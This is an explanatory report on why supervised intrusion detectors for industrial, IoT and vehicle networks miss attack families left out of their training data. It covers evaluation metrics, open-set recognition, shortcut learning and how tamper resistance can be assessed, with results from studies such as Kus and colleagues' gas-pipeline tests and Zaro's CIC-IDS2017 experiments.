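# Why learned intrusion detectors miss attacks absent from their training data, and how resistance to tampering could be assessed

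## What are intrusion detection and tampering, and what counts as an unseen attack?

An intrusion detector is a program that monitors a network, device or vehicle and raises an alarm when activity looks hostile. Many detectors now learn to recognise hostile activity from recordings of past attacks. They do very well when researchers test them on more of the same recordings, but can do very badly on other kinds of attack. Tampering is unauthorised change to a system's hardware, software, learned model, data, sensor inputs or messages. Judging how well a drone or an industrial controller resists tampering is difficult for a related reason, since an attacker may use attacks that the assessor didn't think to try.

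Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested three detectors from earlier work that had reported performance above 99%. They used recorded traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. With every kind of attack in its training data, one detector caught 97.8% of the packets in the category of malicious parameter command injection, where the attacker sends commands that alter the controller's settings. When the researchers removed that category from the training data and retrained the detector from scratch, it caught 2.2% of those packets.

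### Signatures, supervised detectors and benign-only detectors

A signature is a hand-written description of a known attack, such as a particular sequence of packets. A signature-based detector raises an alarm whenever traffic matches one. Kus and colleagues note that this works reasonably well in office networks, because the same malware appears across the internet and someone has usually described it already. Attacks on industrial plants are harder to describe, because an attacker may send only packets that also occur in legitimate operation, timed to push the process into an unsafe state.

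A supervised detector learns from examples labelled benign or attack. The training procedure looks for a combination of values that separates the two groups, without anyone writing the rules. The pipeline detectors are supervised, and the one that fell to 2.2% is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

A benign-only detector, or anomaly detector, learns from normal activity alone and flags whatever deviates from it. Its appeal is that, in principle, it needs no description of any attack. However, earlier research that Kus and colleagues cite found that such detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

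The literature often recognises only two types of intrusion detector. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025), for example, describes signature-based detectors as catching known attacks and anomaly-based detectors as catching new, unknown ones. Supervised detectors fit poorly into either type. Researchers frequently present them as anomaly-based, which implies that they can catch unknown attacks. Kus and colleagues concluded that the three they studied behaved much more like signature detectors, with signatures learned in training. The data a detector learned from is a better guide to what it can catch than the name of its type.

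### From packet to alarm

Turnipseed (2015) made the pipeline recordings at Mississippi State University and describes them in *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research*. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) equipment lets operators monitor and run a plant. He captured the traffic between a master unit, which issues commands, and a remote unit, which operates the pump and valve and stores the sensor readings.

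When the master unit sends a command to change the target pressure, the command travels as a short string of bytes containing the device's address, a function code for the type of operation, the data, and a checksum. Software turns the string into a row of features, which are named values that a model can use. In Turnipseed's dataset, a row holds network information, such as the address, and payload information, such as the pressure and the controller's settings. It also holds a label that marks the row as normal or as an attack. The label is used to train the detector and score its results, but it is not available when the detector is in service.

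The random forest takes the row and returns a score, which could be the share of its trees that vote "attack". If the score is 0.37 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the record raises no alarm. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the record raises an alarm, and so does every harmless record that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

The choice of features matters as much as the model, because a detector cannot catch an attack that leaves no trace in its features. In vehicles, control units communicate over the Controller Area Network (CAN) in frames that carry an 11-bit identifier and at most eight bytes of data. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) separates detectors that use the flow of messages from detectors that inspect the payload. If an attack alters the data but keeps the normal timing, payload inspection can catch it, but a detector that looks only at timing cannot.

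### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

The standard measures are all calculated from four counts. The figures below are invented and describe a detector that examines 10,000 records, 100 of which belong to attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 100 attack records and 9,900 benign ones, and raises an alarm on 90 of the attack records and 99 of the benign ones. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attack records that raise an alarm, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign records that raise one, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, this detector gives more false alarms than true ones because benign records are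 much more common than attack records.

Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is 98.9% in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.0%. An accuracy of 99% therefore does not by itself show that a detector catches attacks. Neither does a high F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, when researchers average it over the benign and attack classes in proportion to their size. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), detectors caught none of the 159 attack flows from two families left out of training, yet the weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

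Another common metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign record. AUROC is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how a detector will perform at the threshold an operator uses. One detector in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), trained only on benign traffic, had an AUROC of 0.88 but caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows when the threshold was set to limit false positives to 1%.

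### The random split

To score a detector, researchers need records it has not learned from. They usually shuffle the whole dataset, train on about 80% of it and test on the other 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, they train and test five times, holding back a different fifth each time, and average the results so that the score depends less on a lucky split.

The pipeline dataset has 274,628 packets, and some 22% of them come from 35 types of attack, or roughly 1,700 packets per type. On average, a random split puts nearly 1,400 packets of each type into training and leaves about 350 for testing, so the detector is tested on new packets from types of attack it has already seen. Very high scores under such conditions are still common. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026), a paper on vehicle networks, cites a detector with accuracies above 99.9% on two attack datasets.

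Kus and colleagues point out the underlying assumption that the detector will be used in a setting similar to its training data. They accept this assumption for image classification but consider it unreasonable in security, because nobody can foresee every risk and attackers keep changing their tools. Their alternative, a held-out-family test, removes one attack family from the training data and measures how much of it the detector still catches. A family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way, such as flooding or port scanning.

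### Four meanings of "new attack"

Papers use "new", "novel" and "unknown" for at least four situations, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

The mildest kind of unseen attack is a variant, a known attack with some detail altered. Three of the pipeline attacks inject random pressure readings. Two send wild values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly stays inside the normal range, with readings such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left only the in-range attack out of training, all three detectors got much worse at catching it, even though the training data still included the other two. Similarly, according to *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026), many published detectors for vehicles rely on signs such as message identifiers that never occur in normal traffic, and they become unreliable once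 the attacker reuses legitimate identifiers.

A new family is a bigger step. From here on, "unseen attack" means an attack whose family is absent from the detector's training data, even if the attack is already known elsewhere. The boundary is not entirely firm, because people define the families and a model may group attacks differently. Two of the three pipeline detectors still caught almost all of the malicious function code attacks when that whole category was held out of training. This is probably because those attacks resemble the reconnaissance attacks left in the training data, which also use function codes that normal operation never uses.

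A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the defender does not yet know. An intruder who gets in through such a flaw may then scan ports in an ordinary way, and a detector that has learned port scans may well catch that part. Conversely, a well-known flooding method is unseen for a detector whose training data contains no flooding. Many papers blur the distinction between zero-day and unseen attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses "zero-day" in its title but measures detection of attack families held out of training.

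Lastly, a familiar attack may occur in a new setting. Althunayyan and colleagues report that the number and type of control units differ between car models, and that the manufacturer keeps the file that defines the messages confidential. A detector trained on one car's traffic can therefore make errors on another car, even if the same attack appeared in the training data. Researchers examine this with a cross-dataset test, training on one recorded dataset and testing on another.

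### Tampering, and four things a defence can do about it

Intrusion and tampering overlap but are not the same. A port scan is hostile but changes nothing, so it is not tampering. Someone who heats a chip until it makes errors is tampering, but may never send a packet.

Althunayyan and colleagues recount a case that involved both intrusion and tampering. Ian Tabor, a security researcher, noticed damage around the front bumper and headlight of his Toyota RAV4 and at first suspected vandals. Thieves had reached the car's CAN wiring there. They injected messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine, then drove the car away without a key. CAN cannot check who sent a message, so the car accepted theirs.

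Tamper resistance is how hard it is for a stated attacker to succeed. Less accessible wiring or messages that carry proof of their sender would have increased it. Tamper detection is noticing the attempt, for example by spotting the injected messages. Tamper evidence is a lasting trace of the attempt, and the damaged bumper was a crude form of it. Tamper response is what the system does next, such as refusing to start the engine. Evidence and resistance are separate properties, so a car that records attacks very well could still be easy to steal.

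*Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence in which these functions interfere with each other. A fine mesh of conductive tracks surrounds the device, a circuit measures the mesh continuously, and a broken track makes the device erase its cryptographic keys. Accidental damage triggers the same response and disables the device, so a false alarm does far more harm than wasting an operator's time. The mesh also relies on attacks producing a known symptom. Someone who drills a hole between the tracks, or who supplies the expected voltage from outside, may not set it off.

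Their own prototype puts a small computer and an array of sensors in a closed box and learns to recognise four types of physical attack. They decided against using a supervised classifier alone because they thought it would very likely mislabel new types of attack, so they placed models of each known behaviour in front of it. They also state a threat model, an account of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. In their model, the attacker is probably a state-funded group or a large criminal organisation that has the device in hand and fully knows its design. "Tamper-resistant" has no definite meaning without such a statement, which is why certification schemes score the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

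### Two samples, both chosen by the defender

A detector's test set and a security assessor's list of attacks have the same weakness because the defender's side chooses which of the possible attacks each one includes. If researchers draw test packets at random from a recording, the detection rate on those packets is a sound estimate for the rest of the recording, with a calculable margin of error. That margin does not cover attacks that an opponent selects, least of all an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence first. Laboratory tests in which a device survives heating, freezing and drilling do not provide a margin of error for such attacks either. Human testers can change approach during a test, unlike a recorded dataset, but they are still limited by their imagination and budget.

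An assessor of autonomous systems, machines or programs that act with little or no human supervision, also needs to know what exactly to check. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) includes security among ten open challenges in writing specifications for such systems. It focuses on the social side of security, namely public trust, data sharing between systems, and how people regard automated vehicles. It says only that the technical side has fairly specific definitions, which people can understand and measure. Its discussion of security does not cover unseen attacks or how to test tamper resistance.

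Abeywickrama and colleagues also ask how to specify what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training, and they discuss incomplete specifications. In their example, a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from that requirement alone reports that none can exist, because nothing in the requirement stops the walls from moving. Once the engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, a controller becomes possible. They do not extend the example to attackers, but if an attacker feeds the robot false distance readings, the effect on the controller is the same as if the walls had moved.

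## Why does a detector trained on known attacks miss a new kind?

Training a supervised detector means searching for a rule that makes few mistakes on recorded examples. An attack family absent from those examples has no effect on the search, so the detector catches such an attack only if the rule happens to classify it as malicious.

### The missing term

A training procedure needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each answer. The simplest one gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ideally, the procedure would find the rule with the lowest average penalty over everything the detector will meet in service. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call this average the ideal risk. They explain that nobody can minimise it directly, because nobody has the probabilities of all the inputs and labels that will occur. The traditional substitute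 is the empirical risk, the average penalty over the recorded examples:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f is the rule, n is the number of records, xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is its label, and L is the loss function.

Suppose the recordings contain only benign traffic and floods. With the simple 0-or-1 penalty, the empirical risk is a weighted sum of two error rates:

training risk = p(benign) × E(benign) + p(flood) × E(flood)

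Each p is a share of the recordings, and each E is the share of that kind of traffic that the rule gets wrong. If attackers in service also send harmful commands, the risk there has a third term:

service risk = q(benign) × E(benign) + q(flood) × E(flood) + q(command) × E(command)

The weights q are the shares in service, which will usually differ from those in the recordings. The larger problem is the last term, which has no counterpart in training. The rule could get every harmful command right or every one wrong without changing the training risk. Another million flood packets would not help, because they only improve the estimate of E(flood). A random test split leaves out the same term, so the test score would not reveal the problem either.

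### A vehicle with one recorded attack

In an invented example, a detector on a vehicle's CAN bus uses two features, the number of messages per second and the value of a command byte, which ranges from 0 to 255. Normal traffic runs at 50 to 200 messages a second, with command values from 0 to 63. The only recorded attack is a flood of 1,000 to 3,000 messages a second, with ordinary command values.

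Floods are easy to carry out on a real CAN bus. As Althunayyan and colleagues explain, the message with the lowest identifier goes first, so an attacker who keeps sending identifier 0 can hold up messages from the engine or brakes without knowing anything about the car's traffic. Forging a single command takes more knowledge but far fewer messages. In the example, command value 200 is harmful and never occurs in the recordings.

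Rule A raises an alarm when the rate is above 600. Rule B raises an alarm when the rate is above 600 or the command value is 200.

| Traffic | Messages per second | Command value | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, recorded | 50–200 | 0–63 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Flood, recorded | 1,000–3,000 | 0–63 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Harmful command, unseen | 120 | 200 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Larger flood, unseen | 5,000 | 0–63 | Alarm | Alarm |
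| Moderate flood, unseen | 400 | 0–63 | No alarm | No alarm |

Both rules classify the recordings perfectly and would score 100% on a random test split, but only rule B catches the harmful command. Training would almost certainly produce something like rule A, because nothing in the recordings connects the value 200 with an attack. A decision tree stops splitting once the message rate has separated the two groups, because no errors remain. Neural networks have a similar tendency. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

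The recordings do not determine the threshold either, because any value between 200 and 1,000 fits them equally well. The value 600 is the midpoint, where a method that keeps the boundary as far as possible from both groups would put it. A threshold of 300 would have caught the moderate flood.

Even the alarm on the larger flood depends partly on the learning method. The rule "Alarm between 600 and 4,000" also fits the recordings perfectly, but it would miss a flood of 5,000. A decision tree would not normally produce that rule, because the second cut removes no errors. Its answer for 3,000 messages a second therefore applies to every higher rate. Geirhos and colleagues call the assumptions built into a model its inductive bias. Where there is no data, this bias determines the answer, and it may not suit the attack.

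*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different rules with equally good test scores. The researchers repeated training in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests of their behaviour under other conditions. Intrusion detectors can vary in the same way. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a transformer (a type of neural network) caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one random seed and none with each of four others. A good result on an unseen attack from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

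### Why some unseen attacks are caught

The larger flood is new to the detector, but it has the high message rate that the rule relies on. The same thing seems to happen in real datasets. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the only held-out attack family that every supervised model caught was distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target at once. The models probably caught it because ordinary denial-of-service floods were still in the training data and have similar traffic volumes.

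*From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) examined this more systematically by holding out attacks in turn and comparing each feature's distribution in the known attacks with its distribution in the set that included the held-out attack. It measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For most attacks the distance was low, around 0.2, and the detectors caught a high share of them. The paper concludes that a detector should classify an unseen attack about as well as one it was trained on if the feature distributions do not differ significantly.

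That condition is a serious limitation because nobody can calculate the distance for an attack that nobody has recorded. The distance can be used only to explain a result afterwards, not to guarantee one in advance. An attacker also has some freedom to choose a method with a large distance.

A detector can also miss a new attack because it resembles benign traffic. The harmful command in the example arrives at 120 messages a second, in the middle of the normal range, so rule A treats it as normal. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* similarly explains why its detectors missed two attack families entirely. The infiltration flows imitated legitimate web sessions, and the bots contacted their controller only infrequently, whereas the attacks in training were mostly floods and scans.

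### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers published so many learned detectors but operators used hardly any. They found that operators usually ran Snort, a signature-based detector, instead. That observation is now sixteen years old, but their explanation does not depend on whether it still holds.

Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with the successes of machine learning at the time, such as character recognition, translation, product recommendations and spam filtering. These are classification problems, with examples of every class available for training. Machine learning is good at finding examples similar to its training data, but the main attraction of anomaly detection was finding attacks that nobody had anticipated. Anomaly detection assumes that attacks look different from normal traffic, an assumption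 Dorothy Denning introduced in 1987. Sommer and Paxson thought that treating everything abnormal as hostile could work well if the model of normality is very precise or if mistakes have minor consequences, but argued that network intrusion detection rarely meets either condition.

Errors in intrusion detection are more serious than errors in product recommendation. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack may be disastrous. Good training data is also scarce, because few organisations have reliably labelled recordings of real attacks.

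Another difficulty is what Sommer and Paxson call the interpretation of results. An anomaly is only an unusual event. A large transfer at three in the morning could be theft or a new backup schedule, and the detector's score does not distinguish between them. The operator has to work out whether the event is hostile before acting.

Normal traffic is also hard to define. The invented vehicle has a fixed range of 50 to 200 messages a second, but the many sessions on an office network vary at every layer, from packet sizes to content. Sommer and Paxson illustrated this with plots of Ethernet traffic from August 1989. The traffic looks almost as uneven when plotted in intervals of 100 seconds as in intervals of 0.01 seconds, so averaging over a longer period does not produce a steady baseline.

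Finally, they considered evaluation hard, because a researcher without representative attacks has little to test against, and they warned that attackers may deliberately mislead the detector. They still recommended learning for narrow tasks with a clear threat model, and considered it better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding unknown ones. This fits supervised detectors fairly well. A detector trained on floods is useful against other floods, even ones that a hand-written signature would miss.

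Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks*, accepted the guidelines as a good start but argued that the algorithms themselves had to change. They reviewed malware designed to avoid detection and identified six flawed assumptions in common learning methods. The most important is the closed-world assumption, that every class of input the system receives in use was also in its training data. An ordinary supervised detector relies on this assumption every time it runs, because it can only label an input "benign" or "attack". Sommer and Paxson used the phrase a little differently, to mean specifying one class and treating everything else as its opposite.

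### Open space risk

Open-set recognition means building classifiers without the closed-world assumption. Scheirer and colleagues first formally defined the problem, for image recognition. They started from the fact that standard classifiers assign labels to regions far from any training example. For example, a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a straight boundary may label everything on one side "dog", including a raccoon. They call the region far from known data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class there.

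They define open space risk as a ratio:

open space risk = (∫ f(x) dx over O) / (∫ f(x) dx over S)

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns input x to the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. O is the part of open space that the classifier assigns to the class. S is a large ball that contains both O and all the training examples of the class. The ratio is therefore the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known example. Open-set recognition means choosing the f that minimises

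open space risk + λ × empirical risk

where λ sets the balance between the two.

The vehicle example shows what the extra term adds. Suppose "benign" is the class of interest, and the known territory is the recorded range of 50 to 200 messages a second with the 64 recorded command values, an area of 150 × 64 = 9,600. Rule A accepts any of the 256 command values at up to 600 messages a second, an area of 600 × 256 = 153,600, so about 94% of what it accepts as benign is open space. Rule B excludes only one command value, so its figure is also about 94%. It catches the harmful command in the example but would miss a harmful command with value 201.

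Rule C accepts traffic as benign only inside the recorded ranges, so its open space risk is zero, and it catches all three unseen attacks in the table. Rules A, B and C all make no errors on the recordings, so their empirical risk is the same, and rule C is preferable only because its open space risk is lower. But if the car is a little busier in service than it was during recording and sends 210 harmless messages a second, rule C raises a false alarm. Benign-only detectors have the same trade-off because they also draw a boundary around normal traffic.

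The 94% depends on how the features are scaled and what counts as close to known data, and Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as only one possible definition. A more basic limit is that what counts as open space depends on the chosen features. If an attacker sends an ordinary command value at an ordinary rate but at a dangerous moment, the record is still close to known data. Rule C therefore accepts it too, even though the rule's open space risk is zero.

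Bendale and Boult (2016) later extended the idea to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They added a layer, OpenMax, that uses the pattern of activity near the end of a network to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. They proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, and it greatly reduced the number of obvious errors on unrelated images.

*Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey with Boult as lead author, is less optimistic. It concludes that current techniques are insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks, even though many come with proofs that bound the risk. It also rejects two older remedies, refusing to classify uncertain inputs and training on an additional "background" class. In the survey's words, "uncertain is not unknown", and an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system. The harmful command at 120 messages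 a second, for example, would not look uncertain because it is far from rule A's threshold.

Low confidence sometimes reveals an unseen attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* retrained its models to distinguish the known attack families, then tried flagging flows that a model had labelled benign with low confidence. With false positives still limited to 1%, average detection of held-out families rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for one type of tree model, but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for a random forest. The retraining may account for part of both results.

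### Shortcuts in the recordings

So far, the detector has relied on a real property of the attack, such as the high message rate of a flood. But a rule can fit the training data because of an accident of recording. If someone recorded all the vehicle's floods on a Tuesday and its normal traffic on other days, a rule that raises an alarm every Tuesday would also fit the data perfectly.

Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. In one experiment, they trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart, and it used location. When the stars and moons no longer kept to those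 corners, it did no better than guessing. They also cite a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

Network traffic contains many such cues. According to *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), the risk is particularly clear for encrypted traffic, where a model cannot read the contents and must rely on headers, timing and other information about the flow. IP addresses may predict the label well in a static test network but become unreliable when a router translates addresses or a network keeps reassigning them.

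In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) looked for shortcuts in a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also recorded each category in a separate period, so the time of a flow was a strong clue to its label.

To see whether models would use that clue, Roy and Minu trained them first on behavioural features alone, such as packet sizes and timing within a flow, and then added the date and time of recording. The clearest result was for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker redirects local traffic through their own machine. LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, caught 35.7% of these flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% with the timestamps. A tree can isolate the period when the attack took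 place and then separate the remaining traffic within it. A linear model, which cannot pick out scattered periods, stayed at 35.5%. The additional detections would not help in service, because the next attack will happen on another date.

Rules A and B scored equally well in training, so the data gave no basis for choosing between them. The timestamps, by contrast, improved LightGBM's score, so any training procedure that minimizes error will tend to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining with another random seed is unlikely to fix it, but removing the timestamps does.

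Removing shortcuts can also reveal how little a detector learned about an attack. Roy and Minu's dataset includes DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through requests that look like ordinary website address lookups. Three of their four models caught 27.8% of the beacon flows when given all features except timestamps, but none of the four caught any when given only behavioural features. Roy and Minu attribute the earlier detections to memorising the attacker's IP address. This is plausible, but the comparison also removed port numbers and protocol details, so it does not isolate the effect of the address. They explain the zero more convincingly by pointing out that each beacon is a small packet that looks like a legitimate lookup. A detector would probably have to examine many flows together to notice the pattern.

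Shortcuts can also make a detector look better at catching unseen attacks than it is. If nearly every attack in a dataset comes from one machine, a detector that has learned that machine's address will also catch a family left out of training, by recognizing the address rather than the attack. A held-out-family test is therefore informative only if the held-out attacks do not share such incidental features with the training attacks.

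## How much does detection fall when a kind of attack is left out of training?

Researchers usually measure the loss across a whole dataset by repeating the held-out-family test for each attack family, training a new detector each time.

In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan and colleagues use "zero-day detection rate" to mean the detection rate on only the attack family left out of training. Despite its name, it measures detection of an unseen family, not of attacks on unknown flaws. Researchers have to calculate it separately because the usual measures can hide the loss. When Sarhan and colleagues left out the Fuzzers family, their random forest detected only 14.8% of those attacks, yet its accuracy over the whole test set was 96.9%.

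The result also depends on the alarm threshold and on whether a close relative of the missing family stays in training.

Intrusion detectors have been tested on attacks missing from their training data since at least 1998, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a comparison using simulated traffic from a small Air Force base. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, who ran it, describe the results in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. Six research groups received seven weeks of recordings with labelled attacks, then searched two weeks of unlabelled recordings that also contained new attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems for each category of attack caught on average between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, but fewer than 25% of the new denial-of-service attacks and fewer than 25% of the new attacks that gave an outsider access to a machine.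 Detection of new probes was not significantly worse, because they used the same protocols and services as the old ones. The best overall system relied on hand-written signatures, so the weakness is not limited to machine learning.

Researchers still use NSL-KDD, a dataset derived from those recordings. The experiments in *Jev-IDS* (2026), for example, use 1,126 attack flows from it. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines, with features such as its duration and packet sizes. Of these flows, 300 belong to attack types absent from the training data, but each type falls into a broad category that the training data covers, such as denial of service. The test is therefore milder than one that leaves a whole category out of training.

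### Six families and four detectors

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a single-author preprint by Abdulhamid Zaro of Hebron University, contains a detailed recent test. Zaro used a release of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of five days of recorded network traffic, that corrects many errors in the original. He removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which a detector could have used as shortcuts. He also discarded about 385,000 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which left 1.7 million flows with 82 features each.

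All four detectors were supervised. The random forest and XGBoost both combine decision trees, and XGBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each one corrects errors of those before it. The other two are neural networks. The 1D-CNN slides small filters along the row of features, and the FT-Transformer learns which features to consider together. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would raise an alarm, and repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed both the selection of flows and the models' starting values.

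When trained on all six attack families, every detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks. The table gives the percentage of each family's attacks that the detectors caught when that family was left out of training, averaged over the seeds.

| Held-out family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
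| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scanning | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

The DDoS family raises all the averages. Without it, the 1D-CNN would average 11.0% and the FT-Transformer 7.4%. Even when two families are similar, training on one does not guarantee that these networks will detect the other. They caught every unseen DDoS flow when DoS was in the training data, but only about 4% of unseen DoS flows when DDoS was.

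The average also depends on how the families are weighted. The table counts every family equally. If Zaro instead weights them by their number of test flows, XGBoost's average rises from 40.2% to 70.0%, because it does well on the two largest families. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each paper reports.

Some of the averages also combine very different results from individual training runs. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The transformer's botnet results varied even more, and Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks individually because they have so few test flows.

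In the main experiment, Zaro assigned flows to training and testing at random, so flows from the same attack session could appear in both. This probably inflates the results on known attacks, but it cannot expose the detectors to a held-out family, because none of that family's flows are in training. Zaro also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. With this split, average detection of held-out families was somewhat lower, at 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN.

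The neural networks were fairly small and trained for only ten passes over the data, so stronger ones might do better. Zaro discloses that an AI research assistant helped draft the paper and write and run the code under Zaro's direction. The code and the results for each seed are public, so others can check the work more easily.

### Good rankings with few alarms

The detectors' scores still helped separate unseen attacks from benign traffic, even when few of the attacks raised an alarm. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 9.7% of them. Both can be true because AUROC compares attacks with all benign flows, while the alarm threshold depends only on the most suspicious 1% of benign flows.

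Suppose a port scan scores higher than 95% of the 40,000 benign flows in the test set. It still ranks below 2,000 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 400 benign flows raise an alarm, so the scan scores well below the threshold. An operator could catch it by lowering the threshold, but would then get about five times as many false alarms. Zaro recommends that researchers report detection at a fixed, realistic false-positive rate as well as AUROC.

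The two benign-only detectors Zaro tested had the same difficulty. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign records, and it treats a record as unusual if the reconstruction error is large. On average, the isolation forest caught 10.5% of the attacks and the autoencoder caught 4.6%. The isolation forest caught no DDoS flows, although every supervised detector caught all of them. It did catch 61.0% of port scans, more than any supervised detector. Zaro attributes the low averages to the many odd but harmless flows in benign traffic, because an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows to be caught.

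*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its supervised detectors got much worse on unseen attacks, and benign-only detectors outperformed them. Part of the disagreement may come from its measures, AUROC and the false-positive rate needed to catch 95% of an attack. The measures cannot explain all of it, because both of Zaro's tree models also had a higher average AUROC on unseen families (about 0.96 for the random forest and 0.97 for XGBoost) than the isolation forest (0.88) or the autoencoder (0.90).

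Zaro's open-set baseline, which flags flows that a model labels benign with low confidence, raised XGBoost's average detection and lowered the random forest's. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%, but the botnet results are among the least reliable. The confidence rule made no difference, because the retrained models caught the same share of every family when Zaro ranked flows by their probability of being any kind of attack. The changes must therefore come from retraining with family labels. Zaro notes that stronger open-set methods exist and might do better.

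### A gas pipeline with seven categories of attack

Industrial traffic is more regular than office traffic, but the gas-pipeline experiment by Kus and colleagues gives little support to the idea that this makes unfamiliar attacks stand out more. Besides the random forest, they tested a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and a BLSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions. They used 35 types of attack in seven categories, and removed first whole categories and then single types from the training data.

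The random forest's fall to 2.2% on malicious parameter commands was the most extreme result. The BLSTM fell from 90.3% to 6.3% on malicious state commands, which interfere with the state of devices such as the pump. Both the random forest and the BLSTM fell below 30% on denial of service. Losses were smaller for false sensor readings and reconnaissance, mostly between 16 and 52 percentage points. The SVM caught only 54.1% of the malicious function codes, while the other two detectors still caught almost all of them.

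The abstract of the same paper gives a different range, with detection "dropping to between 3.2 % and 14.7 % for some types of attacks". The 2.2% in the detailed results lies outside that range, and Kus and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the range. The abstract's figures could be averages or left over from an earlier version of the experiment, but both explanations are guesses. The detailed results are safer to cite because the paper gives the detector and attack category for them. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

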